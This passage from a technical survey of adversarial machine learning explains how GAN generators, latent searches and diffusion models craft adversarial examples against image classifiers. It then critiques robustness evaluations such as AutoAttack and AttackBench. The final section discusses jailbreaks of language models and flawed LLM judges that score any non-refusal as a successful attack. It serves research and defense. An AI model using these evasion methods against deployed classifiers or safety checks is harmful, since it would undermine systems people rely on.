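The gap between attacking feature vectors and attacking real files seems to matter more for some features than for others. In preliminary experiments on Android apps, *PAD* (2023) found that the side effects of modifying an app didn't notably weaken attacks. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) tested PDF detectors hardened against attacks on feature vectors. The hardening worked against attacks on real files when the detector examined the files' content, but had limited effect when it examined their structure. Accounting for "conserved" features, which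 an attacker can't change without breaking the malicious function, improved both kinds of detector.

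## Generating adversarial examples with GANs and other generative models

Almost every attack described so far runs a new search for each input. An attacker with many inputs to alter can instead train a network, called a generator, that outputs a perturbation in a single forward pass. Many attacks that use a generator have a design based on the generative adversarial network, or GAN.

### Two networks trained against each other

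Ian Goodfellow and others introduced GANs in 2014, in separate work from FGSM, as a way to produce realistic images. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Training updates the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Suppose D gives a probability of 0.9 to a real image and 0.2 to a generated one. V is then log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until D gives its image 0.6, V falls to −1.02, and the next updates to D make it better at telling real and generated images apart. When training goes well, the generated images become hard to distinguish from real ones.

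*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes GAN training from adversarial training, since the two are easy to confuse. Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier robust, while a GAN can be trained without a classifier to attack. When an attacker uses a GAN to make adversarial examples, the target classifier's weights stay fixed.

### How AdvGAN works

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which many later attacks build on. Its generator takes an image x instead of random numbers and outputs a perturbation G(x), so the adversarial image is x + G(x). The generator's training minimises

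L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge

where α and β set the relative weights of these terms:

- L_adv measures how far the target model is from predicting the chosen wrong class t. Xiao and colleagues use Carlini and Wagner's logit loss with κ = 0.
- L_GAN is the GAN quantity V with x + G(x) in place of G(z). It favours altered images that the discriminator rates as real. The real images come from the original class, which discourages changes to what the picture shows.
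- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖2 − c) penalises the part of the perturbation's length above c. With c = 0.1, a length of 0.15 adds 0.05 to the loss, and a length of 0.08 adds nothing.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the generator on a batch of images and add its outputs to them.
2. Update the discriminator to separate the altered images from the originals.
3. Run the target model on the altered images and compute L_adv.
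4. Backpropagate all three terms to the generator's weights and update them.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms in step 2 and L_GAN with squared errors, which made training more stable. The generator's term is then proportional to (D(x + G(x)) − 1)².

### Where the target's gradient comes in

AdvGAN still depends on the target's input gradient, but uses it to train the generator. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, write out the chain rule for the generator's weights w. In the notation used here,

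∂L_adv/∂w = (∂G/∂w)ᵀ g

where g is the gradient of L_adv with respect to the target's input, computed at x + G(x). An iterative attack would use g to move the image. AdvGAN multiplies it by one more set of derivatives and moves the generator's weights.

A generator with a single weight can show this on the toy model. Let G(x) = w · (−1, 1), and let the loss be the margin of A over B. At x = (0.6, 0.4) with w = 0, the margin is 0.4 and its input gradient is (2, −2). The derivative of G with respect to w is (−1, 1), so by the chain rule the derivative of the margin with respect to w is −4, and raising w lowers the margin. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update adds 0.04 to w. After three updates the perturbation is (−0.12, 0.12), and the model predicts B. These updates also change the perturbation for every other input, whereas a PGD step changes the perturbation for only one input.

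After training, the attacker runs G once per image and no longer needs the target model or its gradients. Xiao and colleagues call this a "semi-whitebox" attack. It suits an attacker who has temporary access to a model or who has to alter inputs quickly.

"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" suggests using AdvGAN to speed up adversarial training. One difficulty is that each update to the classifier makes the generator slightly out of date, so the generator would have to keep training too.

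### How well AdvGAN did

Xiao and colleagues tested targeted attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time on MNIST and 99.3% on a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. It generated 1,000 examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. These times exclude training the generator.

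Removing the discriminator lowered the attack's success rate on MNIST from 98.3% to 91.1%. Replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on length as well lowered it to 86.2%. The first drop is odd because a realism term restricts the generator, so it should not help an ideal search fool the target. The discriminator may have made training easier.

The tests against defended models are much less convincing. Xiao and colleagues assumed the attacker doesn't know about the defense, so they made examples on an ordinary model and tried them on an adversarially trained version. The results therefore measure how well the examples transfer from one model to the other. The table shows success rates (%) against models trained on multi-step adversarial examples, one of three defenses in the experiment.

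| Target | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4 | 2.96 | 5.6 |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8 | 21.4 | 29.47 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 14.9 | 13.90 | 20.75 |

AdvGAN did best in every row except the second. But the Carlini–Wagner attack used κ = 0, and a larger κ would have been a fairer test because it helps adversarial examples transfer. Ordinary errors may also inflate the CIFAR-10 success rates. Mądry and colleagues' two PGD-trained networks misclassified 20.6% and 12.7% of unaltered images, so if the success rates count every wrong label, much of the apparent success came from images the networks already misclassified.

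AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a public contest, Mądry and colleagues' *mnist challenge* (2017). They published the training code for a robust MNIST network, kept its weights secret and invited others to attack it. AdvGAN came first among the black-box entries and reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. Florian Tramèr's attack, which ran PGD on three separately trained copies of the network, came second and reduced accuracy to 93.54%. Zhu and colleagues mistake the 92.76% for AdvGAN's success rate, but the network made errors on only 7.24% of the altered digits.

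With full access to a public version of the network, AdvGAN lowered accuracy to 88.93%, while Xiao and colleagues list PGD at 93.66%. Restarts would probably have closed much of that gap, judging by the contest's later white-box results, though these come from a network that is not identical to the public one. After the organisers released the secret network's weights, a single run of 100-step PGD lowered its accuracy to 92.52%, 50 restarts lowered it to 89.62%, and the best attack submitted since then lowered it to 88.00%.

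Xiao and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 100 ImageNet-style photographs, with a budget of 0.01 and random target classes, and report 100% success. They showed people each original beside its altered version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered version 49.4% of the time, which is close to chance. This is good evidence that the changes were hard to see, but not that the discriminator was responsible, because the budget allowed each pixel to change by at most two or three intensity levels and the study did not show people PGD examples of the same size.

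### Attacking a black box through a distilled copy

If the attacker can't compute the gradients of the target model b, AdvGAN trains a local model f to reproduce b's outputs, a process called distillation. In the static version, the attacker trains f on ordinary images, freezes it, and then trains the generator against it. This can fail because f may match b on ordinary images but differ from it on adversarial ones.

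The dynamic version therefore alternates between the generator and the copy. After each round of generator training, the attacker sends the new adversarial images to b and trains f to minimise

H(f(x), b(x)) + H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x)))

where H is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs. The second term corrects the copy on the images the generator now produces. The table gives success rates (%).

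| Distillation | MNIST A | MNIST B | MNIST C | ResNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 30.7 | 66.6 | 87.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Dynamic | 93.4 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 78.5 | 81.8 |

The static version worked well only on MNIST model C, probably because the copy had the same architecture as that model. The generator learns from f's gradients and its outputs then have to fool b, so it is more accurate to say that repeated queries make transfer much more reliable than to say, as Xiao and colleagues do, that the attack doesn't rely on transfer. In their tests on defended models, the attack also beat transferred FGSM and Carlini–Wagner examples, though on MNIST those attacks used a different model and sent the target no queries.

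### Generators without a discriminator

A generator needs no discriminator to learn an attack. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, had already trained generators with only a distance term and a term for fooling the target:

β · ‖x′ − x‖2 + ‖f(x′) − r(f(x), t)‖2

Here x′ is the generator's output and f gives the target model's probabilities. The function r raises the probability of class t to 1.5 times the highest probability, then rescales them all to sum to 1. In the toy model, aiming at C turns (0.561, 0.376, 0.062) into about (0.315, 0.211, 0.473). C is now first, and A is still ahead of B. Keeping the other classes in order is meant to avoid unnecessary changes to the image.

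Baluja and Fischer trained one generator for each target digit on MNIST. With one of their designs, average success rose from 66.6% to 82.5% and then 91.4% as they lowered β from 0.010 to 0.005 and then 0.001, but the digits resembled the originals less. The examples transferred poorly to four other classifiers, which assigned the target label only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the classifier used in training.

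Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, also left out the discriminator, after finding that adding its loss gave worse results. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite, so whether a discriminator strengthens an attack seems to depend on the rest of the set-up.

Poursaeed and colleagues also used generators for universal perturbations. They fed the generator one fixed random pattern, so it produced one perturbation, which they added to every image. After training, the attacker can keep the perturbation and discard the generator. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 intensity levels, these perturbations fooled three ImageNet classifiers on 80.1% to 83.7% of images, compared with 77.8% to 78.9% for Moosavi-Dezfooli and others' original method. Under an ℓ2 budget, the generator did better than the original method on two networks but worse on ResNet-152, where it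 fooled the classifier on 79.5% of images, compared with 88.5% for the original method.

### Keeping the output within the budget

PGD enforces its perturbation limit by projection, but a penalty such as AdvGAN's hinge loss only discourages large perturbations. If exceeding the threshold c by 0.05 raises the penalty by less than it lowers L_adv, training will still favor the larger perturbation. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) criticises an earlier generator for leaving perturbation size unbounded, which could make the perturbations visible.

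Poursaeed and colleagues rescale the output instead:

δ = G(x) · min(1, ε/‖G(x)‖)

Under ℓ∞, clipping each pixel of the perturbation to the limit also works, and it preserves more of the perturbation than rescaling does. With ε = 0.02, an output of (0.04, 0.01) becomes (0.02, 0.005) after rescaling and (0.02, 0.01) after clipping. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) notes that Poursaeed and colleagues' objective has no term for minimising distance. Rescaling keeps the perturbation within the limit without such a term, but it doesn't encourage the generator to make perturbations smaller than the limit allows.

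Later attacks use both approaches. AdvFaces, a generator attack on face verification described in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026), has a size penalty of max(ε, ‖G(x)‖2). This equals ε plus AdvGAN's hinge with c = ε, so it gives the same gradients and also doesn't guarantee that the perturbation's norm stays within ε. *GENADA* (2026), an attack on time-series models, passes the generator's output through tanh during training and multiplies it by ε. For the attack itself, it replaces tanh with the sign function, so every value changes by exactly ε.

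### Successors to AdvGAN

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) replaced the generator's image input with random numbers and features from the target model's last convolutional layer. The generator outputs a whole altered image. They report success rates of 98.4% on MNIST, compared with 97.9% for AdvGAN, and 97.2% and 99.92% on two CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 94.7% and 99.3%.

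These gains are hard to attribute to the new design because Mangla and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, while Xiao and colleagues tested targeted ones, which are harder. Mangla and colleagues also give no value for ε, so their perturbations may have been larger. Their method also needs the target model to extract features from every new image, which gives up one of AdvGAN's main advantages.

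Zhu and colleagues' GE-AdvGAN aims at transfer. It replaces g in the chain rule with the sign of an average gradient, computed over ten randomly altered copies of x + G(x). To alter a copy, the attacker adds noise, converts the image to frequencies, multiplies each by a random factor near 1 and converts it back. This applies the averaging used in other transfer attacks to the generator's training. (The published loss has one minus sign too many, which would make the attack lower the classifier's loss, so it is probably a misprint.)

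Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, built a generator that changes the image in several small steps, like an iterative attack:

x_(k+1) = x_k + h · F(x_k, t_k)

NODE-AdvGAN builds a perturbation in small steps, using a trained six-layer network to compute each one. Iterative FGSM computes a new gradient from the target model at each step, while this network relies only on what it learned in training. Five steps worked about as well as more. A second version, NODE-AdvGAN-T, trains with a smaller perturbation budget than it uses in the attack. On CIFAR-10, a generator trained on VGG16 with a budget of 10/255 and tested with 15/255 fooled ResNet18 on 76.97% of images, compared with 52.61% when both budgets were 15/255.

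Other generators differ mainly in the loss used to train them. *NAT* (2025) describes how transfer attacks moved from a cross-entropy loss to one that separates the original and altered images' features at a middle layer of the source model. NAT itself targets individual neurons. *SEBA* (2025) attacks systems, such as game-playing agents, that choose actions from camera images. Its generator can't use the victim's gradients, so it learns to lower the reward predicted by a separate "shadow" network, while a discriminator compares the altered frames with clean ones.

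### Can a generator beat a search?

Under the same budget, the best perturbation for each input is at least as strong as any generator's output. For N inputs,

max over w of (1/N) Σ L(x_i + G_w(x_i), y_i) ≤ (1/N) Σ max over allowed δ_i of L(x_i + δ_i, y_i)

On the left, one set of weights has to serve every input. On the right, each input gets its own perturbation.

Suppose the attacker wants the toy model to misclassify both (0.6, 0.4), which belongs to A, and (0.4, 0.6), which belongs to B. The generator w · (−1, 1) lowers one margin by 4w and raises the other by the same amount, so the average gradient is zero and training makes no progress. Searching for a separate perturbation for each input succeeds with a budget just above 0.1. A better generator, w(x2 − x1) · (1, −1), also succeeds on both inputs when w is 0.6. This formula gives the right direction for each input because the model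 is linear. For a deep network, the useful direction differs from image to image, and the generator has to predict it for images that were not in its training data.

Zhu and colleagues' results fit this. They attacked four ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the success rate (%) on the model used to make the examples, followed by the average rate on three adversarially trained models. NAA transferred best among the methods they compared with their own.

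| Source model | AdvGAN, on source | GE-AdvGAN, on source | Best per-input attack, on source | GE-AdvGAN, transferred | NAA, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 54.7 | 95.9 | 100 | 77.3 | 43.8 |
| Inception v4 | 74.3 | 95.0 | 99.9 | 74.6 | 42.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 33.4 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 64.2 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 34.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 | 73.8 | 54.4 |

A per-input attack performed best on every source model, but GE-AdvGAN transferred much better to other models. One possible reason is that a perturbation rule learned from many images is less able to exploit one model's peculiarities around a single image.

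However, some of the baselines look faulty. The momentum attack fooled ResNet-152 on only 25.1% of images when it used that model's own gradients, but fooled Inception v3 on 52.9% with the same images. AdvGAN's 54.7% on Inception v3 is also hard to reconcile with the 100% that Xiao and colleagues obtained on harder, targeted attacks with less than a sixth of the perturbation budget. Generators are evidently sensitive to how researchers train them.

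By contrast, Xie and colleagues claim that generators beat iterative attacks even on the model used in training. The table shows their success rates (%) for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 15/255, and the time taken to attack 10,000 images on DenseNet121.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.27 | 56.01 | 39.86 | 2.60 s |
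| Iterative FGSM | 90.53 | 91.81 | 69.09 | 17.10 s |
| Iterative FGSM with Nesterov momentum | 90.31 | 97.48 | 72.66 | 17.28 s |
| AdvGAN | 97.06 | 86.87 | 74.67 | 0.12 s |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.54 | 89.39 | 87.09 | 1.08 s |

Even in this table, the momentum attack beat both generators on ResNet34. On the other two networks, the iterative attacks were suspiciously weak. They took ten steps of 2/255 from the original image, with no random start or restarts. Iterative FGSM failed on 31% of images for DenseNet121, whereas in Mądry and colleagues' tests, PGD reduced two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to 0.8% and 3.5% accuracy with about half the perturbation budget.

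The image-quality scores that Xie and colleagues report suggest what went wrong with iterative FGSM. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), which for pixels between 0 and 1 equal −20 log10 of the root-mean-square change. On DenseNet121, iterative FGSM scored 30.56, which corresponds to a typical change of about 7.6/255, half the budget, while AdvGAN scored 24.82, or about 14.6/255. Many of the iterative attack's steps must have cancelled out or left pixels unchanged, which can happen when steps are too long or gradients round to zero. The generators also trained on a logit loss, while FGSM and its variants normally use cross-entropy, which works badly on very confident models.

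The gap is even larger for targeted attacks, where average success is 14.54% for iterative FGSM and 96.86% for NODE-AdvGAN. Xie and colleagues suggest that random cropping during training may have disrupted the classifiers' gradients. But the generator learned from the same classifier's gradients, so those gradients must have contained enough information for a successful attack. The experiment shows that a trained generator can beat a short, untuned search. A fair test would give the search a logit loss, several step sizes and restarts. It could also start PGD from the generator's output and keep the better of the two results, so that the combined attack is never weaker than the generator alone.

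Generators are faster than gradient attacks, but only once trained. NODE-AdvGAN's training made 150 passes through 50,000 images, which takes about 7.5 million gradients from the target model. A gradient attack with ten steps per image needs 100,000 gradients for the 10,000 test images. For a single evaluation of one model, the generator needs about 75 times as many gradients and will usually give a weaker attack. Training a generator is worthwhile for an attacker who expects to alter a very large number of images, or who will lose access to the model.

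### Searching for whole images

The generators described so far mostly start from a given image and change it slightly. Generative models can also produce new inputs that a classifier gets wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes attacks that use a GAN to make small perturbations from those that use generative models to make "unrestricted adversarial examples", which don't have to be close to an original under any norm.

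The usual method is to take a generative model that already produces realistic images and search its latent space, the space of the vectors z that it turns into images. For a target class t, the attacker can solve

minimise L(G(z), t) + λ‖z − z0‖2² over z

The second term keeps z near a starting point z0. By the chain rule, the gradient of the first term is J_G(z)ᵀ g, where J_G is the Jacobian of G and g is the classifier's input gradient at G(z). Each step changes z but not G's weights, and G turns the new z into another image. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea against Defense-GAN.

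A small move in latent space can change every pixel by a large amount, for example by making a handwritten stroke lean further to the right. The search can therefore find misclassified images that an ℓp budget would exclude. However, it can only find images that G can produce, and flaws in those images may cause errors that would not occur on real photographs.

In 2017, Zhao, Dua and Singh trained a second network to convert a real input into a latent vector. They then tried random vectors near it and looked for the closest one whose generated output changed the classifier's prediction. This search needs only the classifier's predictions, and they applied it to text as well as images.

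In 2018, Song, Shu and others used a GAN that takes a class label as well as a noise vector z. They fixed the label and used gradients to search for a z whose generated image the target classifier would assign to a different class. A second classifier, trained as part of the GAN, added a loss term to keep the image in the intended class.

AT-GAN trains a generator to produce adversarial inputs without a search. As *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) describes it, the attacker makes two copies of a trained generator, freezes one, then trains the other until the target misclassifies its outputs, while keeping those outputs close to the frozen copy's. After that, the trained copy turns every new z into an adversarial input in one pass.

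Newer work uses diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many denoising steps. One way to attack with them is to add a small push from the classifier's gradient after each step:

x_(k−1) = denoise(x_k) + s · ∇ log p_t

The gradient moves the image towards the wrong label t, and the next denoising step removes changes that look unnatural. A larger s makes the attack stronger but leaves more unnatural changes for the denoiser to remove. *TAIGen* (2025) generates adversarial images with diffusion models and needs no training. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) generates new pictures of the subject in the original photograph, with a different pose, viewpoint or background, and hides the adversarial changes in that variation. The paper argues that this is more effective than perturbing a single image. An attack that can change so much of the image should succeed more often,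 so its success rate can't be compared fairly with those of attacks that have a fixed budget.

### Why people have to check the labels

When a perturbation is small, the experimenter can assume that the altered image keeps the original's label. An image generated from scratch has no original to take a label from, and it may not show the class that the generator was given.

Suppose that one latent coordinate gradually turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 as it rises from 0 to 1. The classifier starts labeling the image "8" at 0.5 and people do at 0.6, so the classifier is wrong only between those values. A search that keeps lowering the loss for "8" may continue to 0.9, where the classifier is very confident and also correct. Unless a person checks the image, the experimenter would count it as a successful attack, because the GAN was conditioned on the label "3".

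A second classifier can't reliably confirm that a generated image belongs to its intended class. If it labels an image "3" and the target labels it "8", either could be wrong, and the search may have found an image that fools the second classifier instead of the target. Song and others therefore had people label the generated images, and counted an image only if people's labels matched the intended class. If the target misses the intended label on 80 of 100 images, and people choose that label for only 60 of those 80, the attack has found 60 errors.

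In Xiao and colleagues' study, people chose the more realistic of two images. This test would not detect a 3 that had become a realistic 8. That hardly matters for a perturbation of at most 0.01 per pixel. But when an image is made from scratch, people should judge its realism and its label separately, and images whose label they disagree on should not count as classifier errors.

The table compares the two uses of generative models with ordinary gradient attacks.

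| | Gradient attack on each input | Trained generator | Latent or diffusion search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | The perturbation δ | The generator's weights w | The latent vector z, or the image during denoising |
| When the attacker needs the target's gradients | At every step, for every input | During training | At every step, for every image, unless the search uses only the target's answers |
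| Cost | One gradient for FGSM, and up to thousands for stronger attacks | Often millions of gradients in training, then one forward pass per input | A generative model, many passes through it for each image, and people to check labels |
| Strength per input | Highest under a fixed budget, if the attacker tunes the search well | Usually lower on the model used in training, sometimes higher in transfer | Not comparable, because there is no common budget |
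| Size guarantee | Yes, with projection | Only if the attacker clips or rescales the output | None |
| Realism | Depends on the budget | Depends on the budget, and a discriminator may help | Can be high even after large changes, but the true label may change |

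## Judging whether the attack was strong enough

An adversarial example shows that the model is not robust on that input. Anyone can check this by measuring the perturbation, running the altered input through the model and confirming that the label is wrong. When an attack finds no adversarial example, the model may still be vulnerable on that input, because a different loss, step size or starting point might have found one. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

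### Proof instead of search

A certified bound gives a lower limit on robust accuracy by proving, input by input, that no allowed perturbation changes the label. One simple method tracks the range of possible values for each quantity in the model. In the toy model, with an ℓ∞ budget of ε, A's logit can fall no lower than 2.2 − 4ε and B's can rise no higher than 1.8 + 4ε. A's lowest value stays above B's highest for any ε below 0.05, so the input is proven safe up to there. The real boundary is at 0.1. The method underestimates it because it lets x1 be low when computing A's logit and high when computing B's. In a deep network this error builds up from layer to layer, so the bound is usually useless unless the model was trained to keep the error small.

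For models trained for certification, proven robust accuracy can nearly equal accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% and reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which leaves at most 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. On harder data, such models lose much more accuracy on unaltered images. A certified CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 32.24% proven accuracy and 32.64% under attack, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

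### Several attacks, scored input by input

Without a proof of robustness, the best way to avoid being misled by a weak attack is to run several attacks and count an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack leaves 60 of 100 test inputs correctly classified and another leaves 62, but the model misclassifies 8 of the 60 under the second attack. Only 52 inputs are classified correctly under both, so robust accuracy on this test set is at most 52%. Reporting the stronger attack alone would give 60%, and averaging the two would give 61%.

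Croce and Hein's AutoAttack scores models this way, using four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps without restarts
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes
- a targeted version of FAB, the smallest-perturbation attack, also with 100 steps and nine classes
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries

The evaluator has nothing to tune. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack, next to the figure in the paper that proposed each model.

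| Training or defense | Original figure | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

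In the second row, an evaluator who ran only APGD with cross-entropy would have confirmed the original claim, which was twice the correct figure. In the third row, FAB failed on every image and Square Attack did best. No attack is reliable alone, but targeted APGD came closest. It was at most 12 points behind the best single attack on every model Croce and Hein tested, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, about 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

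### What the 2020 re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those, and one MNIST model went from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, so the smallest differences mean little, but sampling can't explain drops of 30 points.

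They also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at every step. They left FAB out because its adversarial examples lie almost on the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct label. All nine models did worse than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Advice was available for many of these papers, but Croce and Hein note that an evaluation could fail even when researchers tried to follow the guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. They wanted a test that didn't depend on the evaluator's skill. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense and say that it isn't the ultimate attack.

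### Where AutoAttack is too weak

Later results support that caution. For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. The two figures are usually the same or nearly the same, but they differ more for some models that researchers made by adding a component to a robust model. The table shows three such models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and one from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, with robust accuracy in per cent.

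| Dataset | Added component | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse, on a different network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Every row shows an improvement under AutoAttack and a loss under the better attack. MeanSparse sets a feature to its average value whenever it is close to that average, which removes small changes and their gradients. APGD with BPDA gets around this. The neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation, and adversarial examples made on the model without the block also fooled the model with it. Testing such transferred examples takes little effort and is worth doing whenever someone adds a component to an existing model.

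The comparison is slightly unfair to the added components, since the original models didn't face an attack designed for them. Even allowing for this, the supposed gains disappear. Judged by AutoAttack alone, a MeanSparse model would lead the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

More computation sometimes makes an attack stronger without any new idea. The robust accuracy of a k-winners-take-all model fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack on this defense resulted in even lower accuracy, though on a different network.

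These cases support using adaptive attacks, as does the risk that designers will fit their defenses to a fixed test, knowingly or not. But adaptive attacks take a lot of time and vary between evaluators, which makes models hard to compare. Croce and colleagues compromise by restricting what their leaderboard accepts. A model must generally have non-zero input gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when it classifies. They also invite outside evaluations that yield a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack. For a new defense, it makes sense to run AutoAttack first, because it is quick and its results are comparable across models, and then to try to break whatever is new about the defense.

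### Testing the attacks themselves

The choice of attack also matters, and papers that propose one usually compare it with other attacks under conditions they choose themselves. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per image. A forward pass and a backward pass each counted as one query, so an ordinary attack got 1,000 steps, and one that also used passes for restarts or tuning got fewer. A wrapper around the model counted the queries, stopped the attack at the limit and kept the smallest successful perturbation, even if the attack itself would have returned a later, worse one.

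The score is based on the curve of accuracy against ε. Let A be the area under an attack's curve, and A* the area under the curve made by taking the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. With ρ as the accuracy on unaltered images and ε0 as the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero,

optimality = (ρε0 − A)/(ρε0 − A*)

If ρ is 0.9, ε0 is 1, A* is 0.3 and A is 0.42, the optimality is 0.48/0.6, or 80%. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known perturbation on every image, and 0% if it never succeeds within ε0. The final score is the average over the models. It is relative to the attacks in the pool, so it doesn't reflect a weakness they all share.

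On CIFAR-10, the best attacks were σ-zero for ℓ0 (98.4%), PDPGD for ℓ1 (93.2%), DDN for ℓ2 (92.9%) and targeted APGD for ℓ∞ (97.6%). PDPGD, a primal-dual method, adjusts the perturbation and the weight of the misclassification condition together. The same attacks were best on ImageNet, except under ℓ1, where APGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%. Ordinary APGD equalled DDN's ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10 but took about two and a half times as long. No attack reached 100%, which is another reason to combine them.

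The differences between versions of the same attack are more worrying. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 26% in ART, a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced this to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before the search could try smaller perturbation budgets. Five starts is a poor default for a test with 2,000 queries, but it is hardly a bug, since restarts normally make an attack stronger. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1% using cross-entropy loss, and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97% using DLR loss.

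Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack differentiate two logits separately, which takes two backward passes. Differentiating the difference between the logits would take only one. Cinà and colleagues also say they found five programming errors, but they describe only three, all of which make an attack crash. For example, one implementation of DeepFool crashes when a label equals the number of classes. Errors that don't cause a crash are harder to notice. One library's version of a boundary-following attack succeeded on only 38% of images, even with no limit on perturbation size.

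*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a July 2025 follow-up by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, has few new measurements. It names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistently strong attacks and describes a public leaderboard that can add a new attack without rerunning the old ones. It also notes that the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and that a certificate based on a faulty attack would be worthless. It recommends checking library code before trusting the result, and AttackBench's figures strongly support this advice.

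### How robust the best models are now

The table gives the highest robust accuracies on RobustBench in spring 2026. The first row is from the leaderboard as of 2 April. The rest are from Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models as of 22 May. That list leaves out a few leaderboard entries.

| Dataset | Budget | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
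| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

This is real progress since Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, which scored 44.04%. But even the best CIFAR-10 model, trained with 300 million synthetic images, misclassifies about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right when their pixels are changed by 3% of the pixel range. That model dates from 2024, and no other model on the leaderboard has overtaken it. Progress may have slowed, or fewer people may be submitting models.

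### Can the same standards apply to language models?

All of this depends on having a budget, a correct label and a gradient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on large language models no longer has these advantages, and that its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. For instance, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful output despite its safety training, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and what the prompt may contain has no natural limit. Gradient search over text is so inefficient that people often find better attacks by hand.

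Scoring the result is difficult too. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the output, and many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defense that filters outputs with something similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still make the same mistakes as the judge. Many of the most important models are closed, and their developers change them without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat the test.

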